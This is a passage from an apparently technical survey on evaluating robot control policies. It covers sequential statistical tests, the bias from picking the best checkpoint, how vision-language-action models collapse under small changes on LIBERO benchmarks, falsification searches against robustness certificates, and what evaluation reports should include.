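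Repeated testing also makes false findings more likely when comparing two policies. If the policies are equally good, and someone applies an ordinary 5% test at ten evenly spaced points and stops at the first significant result, the chance of a false finding is about 19%. Snyder, Hancock and colleagues (2025), in *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?*, warn that adding runs after an inconclusive test also raises this chance. Their method, STEP, allows a check after every pair of runs. The engineer sets the permitted error rate and the maximum number of runs in advance, and STEP then calculates which scores justify stopping at each point. It needed up to 32% fewer runs than earlier methods that also allow early stopping.

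A newer method, N-SCORE, from Snyder, Badithela and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Success*, uses the gambler's argument from the certificates for random disturbances. An imaginary gambler starts with $1 and bets on the new policy. After each pair of runs, the method multiplies the gambler's money by

1 + ξ·(new policy's score − old policy's score),

where the scores lie between 0 and 1, and the stake ξ, also between 0 and 1, depends only on earlier runs. If the new policy is no better on average, the gambler can't expect to profit, so the chance of ever reaching $20 is at most 5%. The engineer can therefore stop as soon as that happens. With ξ = 0.5, it takes eight pairs in which only the new policy succeeds, and each pair in which only the old one succeeds halves the money.

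N-SCORE can use scores that include partial credit, which distinguishes policies in fewer runs than success alone. It needed up to 70% fewer runs than tests with a fixed number of runs, and up to 50% fewer than methods that stop early but count only successes. However, it compares average scores, so a policy that always completes 90% of the task but never finishes would beat one that finishes in 80% of runs and does nothing in the rest.

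### Choosing the best checkpoint

Training usually saves many versions of a network, called *checkpoints*, and engineers want to use the best one. Suppose ten checkpoints all succeed in 80% of runs, and each gets 20 test runs. The best score will average about 18.5 out of 20, so the reported success rate will be about 93% instead of 80%. Testing the chosen checkpoint on a fresh set of runs removes this bias.

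Cowling avoided the problem in the main comparison by always testing the last checkpoint, but ran into it when choosing a training recipe. Cowling adopted the recipe because a trial model trained with it scored nine out of ten. Another model trained with the same recipe and data scored six and then eight.

Larger tests make it less likely that a checkpoint is chosen because it scored well by luck. In *Cognitively Constrained Partners for Zero-Shot Coordination in Real-Time Partitioned Control* (2026), the researchers scored every checkpoint of a few selected agents on 100 fixed starts, checked how many starts they needed to tell typical improvements from luck, and settled on 50.

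Training loss can't replace these runs. *RACE* (2026) points out that a policy can recover from some errors but not others, so a lower average error doesn't necessarily mean more successes. The paper proposes a score that ranks checkpoints using recorded successful runs held out of the training data. In tests on real robots, this ranking correlated positively with actual success. If engineers choose the checkpoint this way, the later test runs give an unbiased success rate because they played no part in the choice.

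### High success that collapses under small changes

Even a precise success rate applies only to the conditions of the test. The clearest evidence comes from *vision-language-action models*, large networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into robot commands. Researchers commonly test them on LIBERO, a collection of simulated manipulation tasks. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) explain in *LIBERO-PRO* that LIBERO's test tasks have the same instructions, objects and goals as its training tasks. Only the objects' starting positions differ, by barely visible amounts.

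Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LIBERO-Plus*, changed one thing at a time for ten models. The success rates for five of them, in percent, were:

| Model | Original | Camera moved | Robot starts in another pose | Lighting changed | Objects moved or added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 76.5 | 1.1 | 4.1 | 4.4 | 31.6 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1 | 59.7 | 37.2 | 85.8 | 77.1 |
| π0 | 94.2 | 15.8 | 6.6 | 79.6 | 70.4 |
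| π0-fast | 85.5 | 66.4 | 24.8 | 73.0 | 70.3 |
| UniVLA | 95.2 | 4.3 | 50.3 | 59.1 | 34.3 |

In the tube formula, a different starting pose changes only δ₀, and a contracting loop would shrink that difference over time. π0's success rate fell from 94.2% to 6.6%, which suggests that its loop doesn't contract over the range of starting poses in the test.

Zhou and colleagues found even sharper drops. They report success rates above 90% on the standard tasks for OpenVLA, π0 and its successor π0.5, although Fei and colleagues measured only 76.5% for OpenVLA. When objects were moved or the task changed slightly, success often fell to zero, but π0.5 kept 38% on one group of tasks with moved objects. OpenVLA and π0 failed completely once an object was more than about 0.2 simulator units from its usual place, and π0.5 did so at about 0.4. The arm often reached for the usual place even when the object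 was gone.

A small drop in success can also be misleading. Rewording the instruction reduced OpenVLA-OFT's success only to 81.5%, but Fei and colleagues found that on one group of tasks the model did about as well with a blank instruction. A policy that ignores an input is robust to errors in it, but can't reliably do tasks that depend on that input. When Fei and colleagues changed the requested object, success fell to nearly zero.

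*LIBERO-MOR* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) extended such tests to the whole control loop. It covered seven models and 22 kinds of disturbance at three strengths, in 93,800 runs. The models' success rates ranged from 79% to 97% without disturbances and from 40% to 63% with them. GR00T-N1.7 and AVA-VLA both succeeded in 95% of undisturbed runs, but fell to 57% and 50% respectively when disturbed. Delayed commands reduced success more than dropped ones for every model. On average, the models kept 48% of their original success rate with delayed commands and 70% with dropped ones.

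The effect of disturbance strength depended on the model and the type of disturbance. As motion blur increased, OpenVLA-OFT kept 61%, then 29%, then 2% of its original success rate, while another model, TBD-VLA, kept about 68% throughout. A distracting instruction reduced OpenVLA-OFT to less than 1% even at the mildest setting, so OpenVLA-OFT doesn't ignore language altogether, at least in the version Chen and colleagues tested.

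Newer models do better. The best of Fei and colleagues' ten models reached 66.4% with a moved camera and 50.3% with a different starting pose. In *Beyond World-Frame Action Heads* (2026), a model that plans its motions in a coordinate frame chosen from what it observes reached 69.7% and 66.0%. *RoboSeed* (2026) reports a model that succeeds in 96.75% of standard runs and, without extra training, in 80.03% of 10,030 LIBERO-Plus variants, a gap of almost 17 points.

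These averages depend heavily on which disturbances the designers chose. Ten of Chen and colleagues' 22 disturbances affect vision and only two affect the surroundings, so the average is not the probability of success in any particular workplace. The results for individual disturbances are more useful, because an engineer can compare each disturbance with the conditions the robot will face.

### Searching for a failure

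Benchmarks apply disturbances chosen in advance. *Falsification* searches for a disturbance that makes the robot fail, usually by trying to lower the robustness value below zero. If a sequence of pushes of size w makes the robot fail, no worst-case certificate can cover pushes of that size or larger, because the same sequence would still be allowed. The largest certified w is therefore a lower bound on what the controller tolerates, and the smallest w at which the search found a failure is an upper bound.

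Suppose the doorway robot's loop really shrinks deviations by λ = 0.9, but its engineers can only prove 0.92. Their tube fits inside the 120 mm margin as long as w is below 120 × (1 − 0.92) = 9.6 mm. To find an upper bound, they simulate the robot with random pushes:

- With pushes of up to 20 mm, 1,000 runs will almost certainly all succeed, because the pushes mostly cancel out.
- With pushes of up to 30 mm, about one run in 1,000 fails.
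- With a steady push of just over 12 mm away from the disc, every run fails.

Random testing alone would put the tolerance between 9.6 and 30 mm, and someone might believe the higher figure. The steady push narrows the range to between 9.6 and 12 mm. If the job involves pushes of up to 11 mm, we don't yet know whether the controller can tolerate them, and proving a better λ could settle the question. If the pushes reach 13 mm, the controller has to change, and more proof work won't help.

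*On the Limits of Robust Control Under Adversarial Disturbances* (2025) studies how large a disturbance must be before no controller can keep a linear system within its constraints. If the doorway robot's motors can correct at most 30 mm per step, no controller can withstand a steady push of 30.1 mm, because the uncorrected remainder grows by 5% per step. Retraining could therefore raise the tolerance from 12 mm to about 30 mm at most.

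For simple systems, the proven bound can equal the worst result found by attack. *Consistent Model Chasing Is Minimax Optimal* (2026) proves that, when pushes are at most 1, a controller for a one-variable system with an unknown parameter never lets the state exceed 1 + Δ, where Δ measures the uncertainty about the parameter. None of the attacks in the paper exceeded this bound, and one derived from the theory reached it. With Δ = 5, the first push moves the state to 1 without revealing anything about the parameter. The state then jumps to 6, which reveals the parameter, and the controller keeps it within 1 from then on.

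Certified regions for neural network controllers can also come close to empirical estimates. In *Learning Neural Network Controllers with Certified Robust Performance via Adversarial Training* (2026), a verifier certified a region of size 12.5 for a simulated pendulum, and a gradient-based search found no states that violate the certificate's condition in a region of size 13.1. The small gap shows that a better verifier could gain little with the same certificate function. The search did not look for failing runs, however, and runs that start outside these regions may still succeed.

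A failing run in simulation refutes a certificate only for the simulated robot. If the model exaggerates the effect of a push, the real robot may withstand that push. Engineers should repeat the failing disturbance on the real machine where that is safe.

### Uncertified but stable

Yoon and Kim's study shows what can lie between the two bounds. At each step, their sampling-based controller makes M random variations of its planned commands, simulates each one, and averages them, giving more weight to those that score better on its objective. It then applies the first command of this average. More samples give a better approximation of the ideal command, so the certificate sets a minimum number of samples instead of a maximum disturbance.

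For a system with one position and one velocity, the certificate requires at least 153 samples. It then guarantees that, apart from the effects of noise and sampling error, the expected deviation shrinks by a factor of 0.943 or better per step. In tests without noise, the measured factors were:

| Samples | Measured factor per step | Status |
|---|---|---|
| 10 and 20 | above 1 | unstable |
| 50 | 0.995 | stable, not certified |
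| 200 | 0.939 | certified |
| 10,000 | 0.755 | certified |

With 50 samples and random noise, none of the 30 runs diverged within 35 steps, so the lack of a certificate didn't mean that the system was unstable. But its control was clearly worse than with 500 samples. It ended 1.65 from its target on average, compared with 0.92.

Yoon and Kim conclude that the certificate's requirement of 153 samples is about five times what is necessary, because 30 were enough in a separate test. The figure of 30 is doubtful, because that test required a factor below 0.99 and the factor measured with 50 samples was 0.995. The test also set a lower standard than the certificate, which guarantees a factor of 0.943. The measured factor first reached 0.943 somewhere between 50 and 200 samples, so 153 may not be very conservative for that guarantee. The requirement of 153 also depends on a constant that Yoon and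 Kim calibrated for this system.

### What a report should state

Kress-Gazit, Hashimoto and colleagues (2024), in *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science*, recommend that researchers describe the test conditions, use several metrics besides the success rate, analyze the results statistically, and explain how the robot fails. A report that also includes a certificate needs a few more entries. For the doorway robot, they might read:

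- **Disturbance set:** pushes of up to 9 mm per step in any direction, for 85 steps, from the nominal start.
- **Margin:** 120 mm, measured in position only.
- **Radius:** 113 mm, calculated with λ = 0.92.
- **Assumptions checked:** λ proved on a model for all states within 200 mm of the nominal run; motor limits included; model error measured at recorded states but not proved between them.
- **Smallest known failure:** a steady push of 12.1 mm per step, in simulation.
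- **Test runs:** 300 independent runs, with the number and the checkpoint fixed in advance, and no failures.
- **Runs outside the certified set:** 12 of the 300 included a push above 9 mm.

The last entry uses the certificate to estimate a success rate. Pushes stayed within the bound in 288 of 300 runs, so we can be 95% confident that at least 93% of future runs under the same conditions will meet the certificate's requirements and succeed. The test runs alone support a higher minimum success rate of about 99%. But if the robot moves to a building where the wind always blows from the same side, those runs no longer represent its conditions, while the certificate still holds for pushes of up to 9 mm.

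Engineers should also record the largest push in each failed run. If the robot fails even though every push stayed below 9 mm, at least one of the certificate's assumptions is false, and the certificate is invalid until someone finds out which.
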